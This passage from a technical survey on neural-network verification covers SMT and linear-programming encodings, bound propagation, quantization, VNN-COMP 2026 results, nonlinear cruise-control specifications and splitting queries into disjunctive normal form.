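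Finally, the formula loses the order of the layers. Running an ACAS Xu network forwards takes 13,000 multiplications, and pushing a range of inputs through it takes about twice as many. In the formula, the same weights are spread across 305 unordered equations, and a general-purpose solver may guess the state of a ReLU in the last layer before it has determined anything about the first. It also cannot test a promising input by running the network, which is often the quickest way to find a counterexample.

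### Computing bounds first

An engineer can remove many of the splits before calling the solver. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. If a ReLU's input is $t = b + \sum_k w_k h_k$, and each $h_k$ lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$, then

$$t \ \ge\ b + \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k l_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k u_k$$

Swapping $l_k$ and $u_k$ gives the upper bound. If the lower bound is at least 0, the ReLU is active on every allowed input. If the upper bound is at most 0, it is always inactive. In either case the ReLU is stable, and the engineer can replace its disjunction with a single equation, $h = t$ if it is active or $h = 0$ if it is inactive, which halves the number of activation patterns.

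In the small network, both ReLUs are unstable when $x$ ranges from −1 to 1. If the specification covers only $x$ between 0.25 and 1, the first ReLU's input is never below 0.25 and the second's is never above −0.25. Both ReLUs are then stable, so $y = x$ and one call to simplex is enough to decide property A.

Interval arithmetic is fast, but it discards the relationships between units. Suppose that $x$ again covers its full range and the network feeds its output into a third unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1.5)$. Interval arithmetic gives $h_1 \le 1$ and $h_2 \le 1$, so $y \le 2$. It doesn't account for $h_1$ and $h_2$ depending on the same $x$, which prevents both from being large at once. Under this bound, the third ReLU's input could reach 0.5, so we can't tell whether the ReLU is always inactive. The triangle relaxation keeps the dependence on $x$ and gives $y \le 1$. The third ReLU's input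 is then at most −0.5, so the ReLU is stably inactive.

Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can compute these tighter bounds automatically. The early verifier Planet, described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), uses this method. It starts with interval arithmetic and builds the triangles from the results. It then minimizes and maximizes each neuron's value under all the triangle constraints together. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, so Planet repeats the process until the improvements become small.

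Planet also adds the negated property to the constraints. This tightens the bounds further, but they then hold only for inputs that violate that property, so Planet must recalculate them for each new property.

These bounds take a long time to compute on larger networks. Ehlers had to simplify LeNet, a classic network for recognizing handwritten digits, because a single linear program for one bound on the original took more than 30 minutes. The triangles also add many constraints that hold regardless of the ReLU states, and Ehlers suspected that this made the usual way of extracting conflict explanations during the search less effective.

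Planet uses a slower method called elastic filtering. It lets the constraints that come from guessed ReLU states be violated, finds the solution that violates them least overall, and then strictly enforces the most violated one. It repeats this until the strictly enforced constraints alone are contradictory. Planet forms the learned clause from those constraints, and Ehlers observed that the clauses were much shorter than without filtering.

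Katz and colleagues describe a riskier shortcut for ReLUs that are almost stable. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.001 and 5, the solver can exclude the small negative part and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution to this narrower query is a genuine counterexample, since it satisfies every original constraint. But an unsat answer doesn't prove that the original query is unsat, because a violation could lie in the excluded part. Relaxations have the opposite weakness, in that their unsat answers hold for the original query but their counterexamples may be spurious.

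The effect of stability on difficulty is strong enough for benchmark designers to exploit. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. To see how this is possible, take a ReLU whose input $t$ always lies between 1 and 3. It is stably active and outputs $t$. The expression

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - t)$$

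also equals $t$, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. The network's behaviour hasn't changed at all, yet a solver now has four patterns to consider where it had one. The benchmark's designers gave the rewritten instances three times as long.

### Encoding the arithmetic of the deployed network

Everything so far treats the network as a function on real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers or, on small devices, low-precision integers, perhaps eight bits wide. Converting a network to low-precision numbers is called quantization, and it can change whether a property holds.

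Property B of the small network requires $y \ge x^2$. Suppose inputs are multiples of 1/8 and the device rounds each ReLU output down to a multiple of 1/4. For $x = 7/8$, the first ReLU should output 0.875, but the device stores 0.75. Since $x^2$ is about 0.766, the quantized network violates B. An exact solver on the real-number encoding would correctly return unsat but miss this violation, because the formula describes the network without rounding.

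Bit-vector encodings avoid the mismatch. In the theory of bit-vectors, a number is a fixed-length string of bits, and the operations reproduce a processor's overflow, shifts and rounding. A ReLU is easy to express, since the leading bit of a signed integer shows whether it is negative. Weighted sums are harder to handle because solvers usually translate bit-vector formulas into purely Boolean ones, a technique called bit-blasting. Multiplying by an 8-bit weight means adding up to eight shifted copies of the input, so a network with as many weights as ACAS Xu can need around 100,000 such copies. Each addition becomes a chain of carry bits. Simplex would treat the whole weighted sum as one equation, but the SAT solver has to process it bit by bit.

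Floating-point encodings are even more complex. To add two floating-point numbers, a processor lines up their exponents, adds, rescales and rounds, and the formula must describe every step. It must also fix the order of the additions, because rounding can make the result depend on it. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing, because the exact sum falls between two representable numbers and rounds back down. Adding a second 1 changes nothing either, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the result gives 16,777,218. Software libraries may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so a proof for one order may not hold for another.

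Some researchers accept these drawbacks because they have little choice given the target device. Sena's dissertation at the Federal University of Amazonas combines SMT solving with software model checking, which systematically explores a program's possible executions, to find vulnerabilities in networks that run on limited-precision hardware.

Modelling the actual hardware also appears to make the general problem harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that bit-exact verification of quantized networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. Real-number verification of ReLU networks with linear specifications is only NP-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

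The theorem matters less for any particular device, because the device's word length is fixed. With eight-bit words, for example, you can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, so the problem is back in NP. The extra hardness arises only when the word length can vary and the problem states it as a number, so that ten digits can specify a word length of a billion bits. Henzinger and colleagues also made SMT-based verification of quantized networks up to a thousand times faster.

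### General-purpose solvers on linear properties, 2010 to 2018

The early experiments used sigmoid networks. Pulina and Tacchella replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise linear approximation, gave the result to an SMT solver, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample. According to Ehlers, their 2010 networks had six nodes. In 2011 they compared solvers and found the encodings hard for all of them. *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012) extensively evaluated the solvers available at the time. Katz and colleagues put the limit of this approach at 20 hidden nodes.

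That figure understates what the solvers could do, because a sigmoid needs more pieces than a ReLU. With ten pieces each, for example, 20 sigmoids have $10^{20}$ combinations, about as many as 66 ReLUs.

Ehlers also reports a 2015 experiment in which Scheibler and colleagues used iSAT3, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, on a network that controlled an inverted pendulum. Even after they had adapted the solver, 26 nodes were already a challenge. The network was only part of the difficulty, because the pendulum's physics was also nonlinear and the query had to cover several time steps.

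Katz and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of solvers on ReLU networks. They used two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output can reach a certain value. Every query had a solution, and each solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 (predecessor of cvc5) | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
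| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison did not measure how well the solvers prove properties. Proofs are usually harder because the solver must rule out every activation pattern instead of finding one that works.

Katz and colleagues attributed the poor results to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and to exact arithmetic. The Gurobi row suggests that the ReLUs matter more, since Gurobi computes in floating point yet timed out on five queries. According to its logs, it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise. It also used a very large $M$, which provided almost no information about ReLUs whose state was undetermined.

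Ehlers's experiments support this reading. They used a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has 40 linear nodes, a layer of max-pooling nodes (which output the largest of their inputs), 19 ReLUs and two output ReLUs. For each of 100 example situations, Ehlers searched for the largest change to the inputs that could not alter the prediction. This produced 500 queries, each with a one-hour time limit.

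Yices and Gurobi were both too slow to be practical on the plain encoding, and Z3 was much slower than Yices. Yices and Gurobi became much faster when Ehlers added the triangle constraints, even though their times included computing the bounds. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was faster than Planet on most queries. The added constraints don't change the query's solutions, and Yices used exact arithmetic with and without them, so the improvement must come from the bounds.

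Bounds help least when a property is close to the borderline between true and false. Ehlers used Planet to search for an image that a simplified digit-recognition network scores higher as a "2" than as any other digit, by a given margin. Planet found one in about four and a half minutes for a margin of 20 and in about 33 minutes for a margin of 30. It proved in less than five minutes that no image reaches a margin of 50, but it had no answer for a margin of 35 after four hours.

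In 2018, Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. They combined the strengths of existing methods to make verification about a hundred times faster than the previous state of the art. After that, the main questions were how to compute good bounds quickly and where to split, and general-purpose solvers helped little with either.

### The state of the field in 2026

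The leading verifiers now use bound propagation with branch and bound, and most of them run on graphics processors. At VNN-COMP 2026, α-β-CROWN won the regular track and decided 3,164 of the track's 3,373 instances, or 94%.

| Rank | Verifier | Instances decided | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α-β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
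| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |

The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, is new, and its team built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Even NeuralSAT, which uses DPLL(T) search, relies on bound propagation.

Bound propagation replaces Ehlers's linear programs with something much cheaper. Each unstable ReLU gets one line above it and one line below it, and the verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the input. The upper line is the slanted edge of the triangle. The lower line can be $h \ge \alpha t$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the small network, the lower lines give

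$$y \ \ge\ \alpha_1 x + \alpha_2(-x) = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, this proves only that $y \ge -1$. With equal slopes, it proves that $y \ge 0$, the best possible bound. The "α" in α-β-CROWN refers to improving these slopes in small steps by gradient ascent. The "β" refers to a way of including the ReLU states that the search has already fixed. The calculation consists of floating-point matrix operations, which graphics processors do very quickly. These processors are poorly suited to exact fractions of ever-growing length.

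SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, looks for counterexamples by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, first in its basic form and then with optimized slopes. Unlike branch and bound, it never splits the problem into smaller ones. It decided 1,551 instances, or 46%. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544), so branch and bound helps mainly with proofs.

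Time limits are another measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex took about 2 hours 40 minutes per network, on average, to prove that the "clear of conflict" score stays at or below 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and it timed out on four of the 45 networks. VNN-COMP 2026 reused the original ACAS Xu properties in 186 instances and allowed 116 seconds for each.

According to the teams' own descriptions, SobolBox, which came twelfth, is the only one of the 13 entrants that uses Z3. SobolBox samples the network at many points, then searches for its largest and smallest outputs. Z3 reads the input limits from the specification and compares the output range found by the search with the property. Z3 never receives the network itself, so SobolBox avoids the overhead of encoding it as a formula. But because the search may miss the true extremes, SobolBox's unsat answers are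 not proofs.

Some researchers still build on SMT solving because they want to use the conflicts it records. Li and Li's tool, MUC-G4, verifies networks compressed by quantization or by pruning, which removes connections. While verifying the original network, the tool collects minimal unsat cores, which are contradictory sets of constraints with no unnecessary members. It then checks which cores remain contradictory in the compressed network and uses them to skip parts of the search. Elsaleh and colleagues could reuse conflicts without this check because their network stayed the same.

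Li and Li tested MUC-G4 on quantized versions of the ACAS Xu networks and on pruned digit-recognition networks with 20 to 200 hidden ReLUs. After quantization, at least 95% of the cores survived in about 94% of cases. Fewer survived pruning; in a sixth of cases, at most a fifth did. Compared with the same solver starting from scratch, MUC-G4 was on average 14 times faster on ACAS Xu and nine times faster on the digit networks.

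Even here, MUC-G4 uses only Z3's SAT solver and checks the arithmetic with a linear programming solver. Li and Li acknowledge that overall performance may be unsatisfactory and attribute this largely to the linear programming solver. They chose an ordinary one so that another verifier's search strategy would not affect the comparison, and they suggest that a specialized neural network verifier could replace it.

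## Nonlinear specifications and the solvers that accept them

Specialized verifiers have overtaken general-purpose solvers on linear properties, but for years the older tools kept the advantage of accepting specifications that contain squares and products, which most network verifiers could not handle. Such specifications are hard to avoid when a network controls a moving object.

### Where nonlinear properties come from

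Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so any rule requiring a driver to leave enough room to stop contains a squared term, as in the cruise-control atom $p - v^2/(2B) \ge 0$. Squared terms also arise in the collision-avoidance study by Teuber and colleagues, where a pilot who follows an advisory accelerates vertically at a quarter or a third of $g$ or more, so the altitude follows a parabola. Specifications for power grids contain sines and cosines. The VNN-COMP benchmark ml4acopf, for example, checks whether a network's proposed settings for a grid obey the equations of alternating current.

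Nonlinear properties also arise because engineers want guarantees that hold over time. A controller acts repeatedly, and each decision changes its next input. Some tools check a controller by following every possible trajectory forwards in time, but the approximation errors build up. Teuber and colleagues tried four such tools on cruise control, and only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states of interest.

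The alternative is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves as long as every decision meets certain conditions. The verifier then only has to check one decision at a time, and the guarantee has no time limit. However, the boundaries of these sets are usually curved.

In some cases engineers can work out the invariant by hand, together with a control envelope, which lists the safe actions in each state. They prove once that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe forever, and then check that the network always picks an action from the list. Teuber and colleagues did this for a network that steers a zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. The network had flown 30,000 time steps in simulation without a crash, but the check showed that it chose potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The simulation had missed them because the dangerous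 sequences of gusts were extremely rare.

When nobody has worked out an envelope, a second network can learn the invariant. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, study networks of this type. A control barrier function $\mathcal{B}$ assigns a number to every state $x$, and the invariant is the set where $\mathcal{B}(x) \ge 0$. This set must lie entirely within the safe states. If the system moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control, then every state in the set must also have some permitted $u$ with

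$$\nabla \mathcal{B}(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x) + g(x)\,u\bigr) + \alpha(\mathcal{B}(x)) \ \ge\ 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $\mathcal{B}$ changes as the system moves, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. At the edge of the set, where $\mathcal{B}$ is zero, the condition requires some control to keep $\mathcal{B}$ from falling. Inside the set, $\mathcal{B}$ may fall, but only at a limited rate. The condition is nonlinear because it multiplies a network's gradient by the system's dynamics.

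Lyapunov functions lead to similar formulas. A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at a target state and decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system settles at the target.

### The cruise-control specification

The cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues is small enough to write out. Let $p$ be the gap to the car in front and $v$ the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative while the car is closing in. The network reads $p$ and $v$ and chooses a relative acceleration $a$, where positive values push the cars apart. It makes a new choice at least every $T = 0.1$ seconds, and the strongest braking is $B = 100$. The invariant is

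$$p > 0 \ \wedge\ p \ge \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

so the car always has room for an emergency stop.

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits $a = 0$ if there will still be enough room at the next decision:

$$2B\,(p + Tv) > v^2$$

For any other $a$, both the gap and the speed will have changed by then, so the condition becomes

$$2B\left(p + Tv + \tfrac12 T^2 a\right) > (v + Ta)^2$$

The car must also avoid hitting the one in front between decisions. If the gap shrinks and then grows within the interval, its smallest value is $p - v^2/(2a)$, so the envelope requires $v^2 < 2ap$ in that case.

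Suppose the gap is 5 and $v$ is −25. The stopping distance is $625/200 = 3.125$, so the state is inside the invariant. If the network chose $a = 0$, the gap would shrink to 2.5 before the next decision while the stopping distance stayed at 3.125, so the envelope forbids this choice. By the inequality, the network must choose an $a$ greater than about 21.6, a little over a fifth of full braking. ACC_Large, one of the networks that Teuber and colleagues trained, makes a wrong decision near this state and causes a crash.

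The query is whether there is a state inside the invariant where the network's choice is outside the envelope. A verifier for linear properties cannot accept this query, for two reasons. First, it describes the allowed inputs as a shape with flat sides, such as a box, and no finite number of flat sides matches the curve $p = v^2/200$ exactly. Second, expanding $(v + Ta)^2$ in the envelope produces the term $2Tva$, which multiplies an input of the network by its output.

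Dropping the nonlinear atoms would not work either, because without the invariant the query would include states such as $p = 1$ and $v = -25$, where a crash is unavoidable whatever the network does. A counterexample from such a state would not indicate a flaw in the network.

### How exact solvers decide polynomial formulas

General-purpose solvers have several ways of handling polynomials. Property B of the small network, $y \ge x^2$, is enough to compare them. When the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, the network computes $y = x$, and the query becomes

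$$0 \le x \le 1 \ \wedge\ y = x \ \wedge\ y < x^2$$

**Cylindrical algebraic decomposition** (CAD) divides the space of all variables into cells where each polynomial in the query has a constant sign (positive, negative or zero). The query's truth value can't change within a cell, so testing one point per cell is enough to decide whether the query is satisfiable.

To find the cells, CAD eliminates the variables one at a time. Here it eliminates $y$ by finding where the line $y = x$ meets the parabola $y = x^2$, which is at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. These two points divide the $x$-axis into five pieces, the two points and three open intervals. Above each interval, the line and the parabola stay in the same order and divide the vertical strip into five cells. Above each of the two points, there are only three cells. None of the resulting 21 cells satisfies the query, so the answer is unsat.

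The method is complete, but the cost grows terribly with the number of variables. Eliminating a variable means finding where each pair of surfaces meets, and this can roughly square both the number of polynomials and their degree. Ten polynomials may become a hundred, then ten thousand, then a hundred million after only three eliminations. Teuber and colleagues put the worst case for a direct encoding at

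$$2^{\,M + 2^{\,N + I}}$$

where $M$ is the number of atoms, $N$ the number of ReLUs and $I$ the number of inputs. ACC_Large has four layers of 64 ReLUs and two inputs, so the upper exponent is 258.

**Model-constructing search**, which Z3 uses for polynomial arithmetic, tries to avoid computing most of the cells. The solver picks a value for one variable, then looks for a value of the next that fits. If it starts with $x = \tfrac12$, then $y$ must equal ½ and be less than ¼, which is impossible. The solver then uses the algebra behind CAD to find out how far this conflict extends. Since the line and the parabola do not cross between 0 and 1, the conflict holds on that whole interval, and the solver learns a clause that excludes it. It then tries $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, which also fail because $y$ would have to both equal and be less than the same number, so the solver has tested three points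 instead of computing 21 cells.

This is also clause learning, but the learned clauses rule out regions of numbers instead of activation patterns. In the worst case, the solver still has to visit a huge number of cells, and each explanation can require the same slow eliminations as CAD.

**Incremental linearization**, which MathSAT uses, postpones the nonlinear part. The solver replaces each product with a new variable and at first assumes nothing about it. With $m$ in place of $x^2$, the query is linear:

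$$0 \le x \le 1 \ \wedge\ y = x \ \wedge\ y < m$$

An ordinary linear solver might return $x = \tfrac12$, $y = \tfrac12$, $m = 1$. This candidate is spurious because $m$ should be $\tfrac14$. The solver detects this by computing the square, then adds a lemma, a linear fact about squares that rules the candidate out. One suitable lemma is that $m \le x$ whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1, since the parabola lies below the straight line joining its points at 0 and 1. This gives the contradiction $y < m \le x = y$, so the answer is unsat after a single lemma.

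An exact solver can therefore also generate spurious counterexamples, perhaps thousands, but it refutes each one internally instead of returning it. Every lemma holds for real multiplication, so an unsat answer is sound, and the solver returns sat only when the products in its solution are correct.

The method may never finish. For the query $x^2 = 2$, the linear solver proposes fractions, and no fraction has a square of exactly 2. Each lemma excludes one candidate, and the next is a little closer to $\sqrt2$ but still wrong. Methods based on CAD avoid this problem because they can represent the solution exactly, as the positive root of $x^2 - 2$. Solvers therefore often combine techniques. For example, cvc5 uses incremental linearization together with a relative of CAD.

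Cylindrical algebraic decomposition can decide every polynomial query, so in theory an exact solver never has to return `unknown` on one. In practice, solvers first try faster methods that do not always succeed, and may return `unknown` when these methods make no further progress or when memory or time runs short. For queries with sines or exponentials, `unknown` is sometimes unavoidable because no algorithm decides every such formula. dReal handles these functions by allowing approximate solutions.

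### A test on a cruise-control network

Teuber and colleagues ran the cruise-control query on six general-purpose tools and on their own tool, N³V. The six included Z3++ and cvc5, which had taken the first two places for polynomial real arithmetic in the 2023 SMT solver competition, and MathSAT, which the team chose for its incremental linearization. They also included Mathematica, which is a computer algebra system, not an SMT solver. Each tool had 12 hours per query.

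The first query concerned ACC_Large, which is unsafe. The second concerned a version retrained twice, each time with about 13% of the training runs starting in regions where N³V had found counterexamples.

| Tool | ACC_Large | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal | timeout | timeout |
| cvc5 | timeout | timeout |
| MathSAT | timeout | timeout |
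| Z3 | unknown (510 s) | unknown (1,793 s) |
| Z3++ | unknown (2,550 s) | unknown (2,269 s) |
| N³V | sat (87 s) | unsat (124 s) |

None of the six general-purpose tools returned a wrong answer or a useful one. Z3 and Z3++ stopped long before the time limit, for reasons Teuber and colleagues do not report.

About 3% of ACC_Large's inputs lead to unsafe actions, so running the network on random inputs would reveal a violation after about 33 tries on average. The solvers, which were given the network only as a formula, found none.

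The polynomials are only part of the problem. Teuber and colleagues also tried a linear version of the query, which enclosed the curves in boxes, following a method that other researchers had developed for a collision-avoidance network. Z3 had still not finished this version on ACC_Large after 50 hours. N³V uses Z3 successfully because it handles the network with a linear verifier and gives Z3 only small polynomial queries about the two inputs. The solvers seem to fail when hundreds of ReLUs and curved constraints appear in the same formula.

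This is a narrow test, with one case study and two networks of the same architecture. The winning tool's developers ran it themselves, ran each experiment only once, and used a single encoding of the network, produced by a software package called Lantern. Ehlers's experiments on linear properties showed how much the encoding can matter, and adding triangle constraints might have helped here too. Still, N³V finished the second query about 350 times faster than the time limit that three of the other tools exhausted, so better settings would have had to speed those tools up by at least that factor to match it.

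The unsat answer also has an exception, because the retrained network is still unsafe when the gap is below 0.08 and the relative speed is between −2 and 0.1. N³V's proof covers everything outside that region, and Teuber and colleagues suggest emergency braking as a backup within it.

### Moving the nonlinear terms into the network

A different approach is to build the nonlinear part of the specification into the network. For property B, an engineer can add one more output,

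$$d = y - x^2$$

and ask the verifier to prove that $d \ge 0$. The specification is now linear, and the square has become one more operation inside the network. The verifier needs straight-line bounds for squaring, just as it needs them for a ReLU.

On the range from −1 to 1, the best upper line for $x^2$ is the constant 1. Since $y$ can be as low as 0, the verifier can show only that $d \ge -1$. It then splits the range at zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the network computes $y = x$, and the upper line for the square is $x^2 \le x$, which gives $d \ge 0$. The other half works the same way. Incremental linearization used the same inequality, $x^2 \le x$, as a lemma, but bound propagation computes such lines quickly for every operation in the network and splits the inputs where the lines are too loose.

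Several VNN-COMP benchmarks have this form. In ml4acopf, the first part of the network predicts power grid settings and the second calculates how badly they violate the physical constraints. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers put this calculation in the network because VNN-LIB did not support trigonometric functions. In 2026, α-β-CROWN decided 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances and Vibecheck decided 66.

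The cersyve benchmark does the same for safety certificates. Each of its networks combines a learned certificate with the control policy, the safety constraints and the dynamics of a system with two to six state variables. The verifier only has to check two inequalities on the output, one to show that the certificate respects the safety constraints and one to show that the system cannot leave the certified set. Three verifiers, including NeuralSAT, decided all 12 instances.

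Some designers go further and replace the physics with a network. In LSNC-ReLU, a Lyapunov benchmark, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion of a quadrotor drone. This removes every nonlinearity except the ReLUs, but a proof then applies to the approximation, not to the original equations. Even so, only α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 queries, and no other verifier decided more than nine.

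Vertovec and colleagues keep the real dynamics. They extend bound propagation to the gradient of a network, which the barrier condition needs. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, and each matrix depends on the input. The verifier therefore has to bound products of two varying quantities. Suppose that $r$ is at least $r_l$ and $s$ is at least $s_l$. Then $(r - r_l)(s - s_l)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

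$$rs \ \ge\ r_l\,s + s_l\,r - r_l s_l$$

The right-hand side is linear in $r$ and $s$. The upper limits $r_u$ and $s_u$ give a second lower bound in the same way, and similar arguments give upper bounds. Together, these bounds form the McCormick relaxation. If $r$ and $s$ both lie between −1 and 1, the two lower bounds are $-r - s - 1$ and $r + s - 1$. At $r = s = 0$ both equal −1, although the true product is 0. Halving both ranges cuts this worst-case error to a quarter, so splitting the problem into smaller regions quickly tightens the bounds.

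Vertovec and colleagues combine these bounds with linear bounds on the dynamics to get a linear condition that implies the original one. Where the linear condition fails, the barrier function may still be valid, so the method divides that part of the state space into smaller pieces and tries again. It can check many pieces in parallel on a GPU. Earlier branch-and-bound methods for barrier functions worked only for ReLU networks, whose gradients are easy to compute, but this one also handles smooth activation functions.

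In their experiments, the method verified larger networks than the leading SMT-based tools for barrier functions could. The task is harder still when a second network acts as the controller. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier work on guarantees without a time limit had handled at most 30 neurons in settings like theirs. For continuous-time systems, it had used dReal and verified only single-layer linear controller networks.

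If a specification is folded into the network, the verifier checks a different file from the one that runs in the finished product. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to the related practice of merging several networks into one file before verification. A mistake in the added layers would also change the property without anyone noticing.

### Nonlinear queries in VNN-LIB 2.0 and VNN-COMP 2026

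VNN-LIB 2.0 makes some of this folding unnecessary. Its grammar allows sums, differences and products of variables, so a user can write polynomial atoms directly. With the gap as `X[0]` and the relative speed as `X[1]`, the curved part of the cruise-control invariant is a single line:

```
(assert (>= (* 200.0 X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])))
```

Division, sine and exponential are not available. Users can usually rewrite a condition to avoid division. For example, the cruise-control specification contains the condition $-v/a > T$, which becomes $-v > Ta$ for positive $a$ and $-v < Ta$ for negative $a$. Users still have to build power-grid equations with sines into the network itself.

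Sources differ on how new the products are. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the advances of version 2.0, but Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are the same as in version 1.0. Both descriptions make sense because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each tool accepted its own variant, so benchmark designers could rely only on the simplest conditions. Even a linear condition involving both inputs and outputs required a workaround in the LinearizeNN benchmark, whose designers routed the inputs through to the network's output.

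Other additions are clearly new. A query can refer to several networks, or to the same network applied to several inputs. The second option lets users state that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. Queries can also constrain hidden layers. Users must now declare the numeric type of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point, whereas version 1.0 left the type open.

VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark called adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026, available only in the new format. It has one network and 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Five verifiers scored on it:

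| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Decided (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

None of these is a general-purpose SMT solver. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that off-the-shelf network verifiers were limited to linear queries. Two years later, three such verifiers decided nearly every instance of a nonlinear benchmark within minutes. The competition report does not describe the benchmark's formulas, so it is unclear how these instances compare in difficulty with the queries on ACC_Large.

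Some results in the table also conflict. α-β-CROWN proved 34 instances safe, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, and 34 and 17 add up to more than the 50 instances. So on at least one instance, one verifier reported a proof and another a counterexample, yet none of them received a penalty. Under the competition's rules, this can happen only if the counterexample misses the exact output conditions by at most 0.0001. Such a counterexample would be spurious under a strict reading of those conditions.

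## Breaking a specification into conjunctions

A network verifier may reject the cruise-control query because of its logical structure as well as its curved atoms. The query nests "and", "or" and "not" several levels deep, and most verifiers accept only one simple arrangement of them.

A typical verifier takes one set of inputs, usually a box, works out what the network can output on it, and compares the result with an unsafe set. It cannot handle an "or" between different sets of inputs. Solvers based on simplex need an even more restricted format. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines a query as a linear program together with a set of ReLU constraints. This format allows choices only between ReLU states, so it cannot express an "or" from the specification.

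The VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar of Roy and colleagues lets users nest "and" and "or" freely, but verifiers may support only a subset of the language. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a set of "logics" that describe these subsets. Verifiers that follow the standard also have a command that lists their capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these lists, so users can search for a tool that accepts, for example, polynomial arithmetic.

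The grammar has no "not", but negations are easy to remove. Negating a formula swaps "and" with "or" and turns each atom into its opposite, as $y \le 1$ became $y > 1$ in the query for property A. This barely lengthens the formula. Separating the remaining mix of "and" and "or" into conjunctions takes much more work.

### Normalized queries

Teuber and colleagues call a query normalized if it has the form

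$$I(x) \ \wedge\ \bigl(U_1(x,y) \vee U_2(x,y) \vee \dots \vee U_k(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $I$ and every $U_i$ are conjunctions of atoms. $I$ describes one region of inputs. Each $U_i$ describes one unsafe case, and its atoms concern either the outputs alone or inputs and outputs together.

The small network, which computes $y = |x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, can serve as an example again. Property C has two parts:

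- If $x \ge \tfrac12$, then $y$ lies between ½ and 1.
- If $x < \tfrac12$, then $y$ lies between 0 and 1.

The property is true. Its violation condition, leaving out the range of $x$, is

$$\bigl(x \ge \tfrac12 \wedge (y < \tfrac12 \vee y > 1)\bigr)\ \vee\ \bigl(x < \tfrac12 \wedge (y < 0 \vee y > 1)\bigr)$$

This is not normalized, because the input atoms $x \ge \tfrac12$ and $x < \tfrac12$ are inside an "or". Two normalized queries cover the same violations:

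$$\tfrac12 \le x \le 1 \ \wedge\ (y < \tfrac12 \vee y > 1)$$

$$-1 \le x < \tfrac12 \ \wedge\ (y < 0 \vee y > 1)$$

A verifier can answer each of them with one pass through the network. On the first input region, $y$ ranges from ½ to 1, and on the second from 0 to 1. Neither range overlaps an unsafe case.

### Expanding the formula

The most direct method is to multiply the formula out, as in algebra, so $A \wedge (B \vee C)$ becomes $(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge C)$. The result is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of conjunctions. The DNF of property C has four conjunctions, one for each combination of an input region and an unsafe case.

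*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that negates the property, expands it into DNF and creates a separate verification problem for each conjunction. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds if and only if all the resulting properties do.

Many verifiers accept only one type of output condition, so DNNV also moves the output constraints into the network. If a conjunction requires $a_j \cdot y \le b_j$ for several $j$, DNNV adds layers that compute

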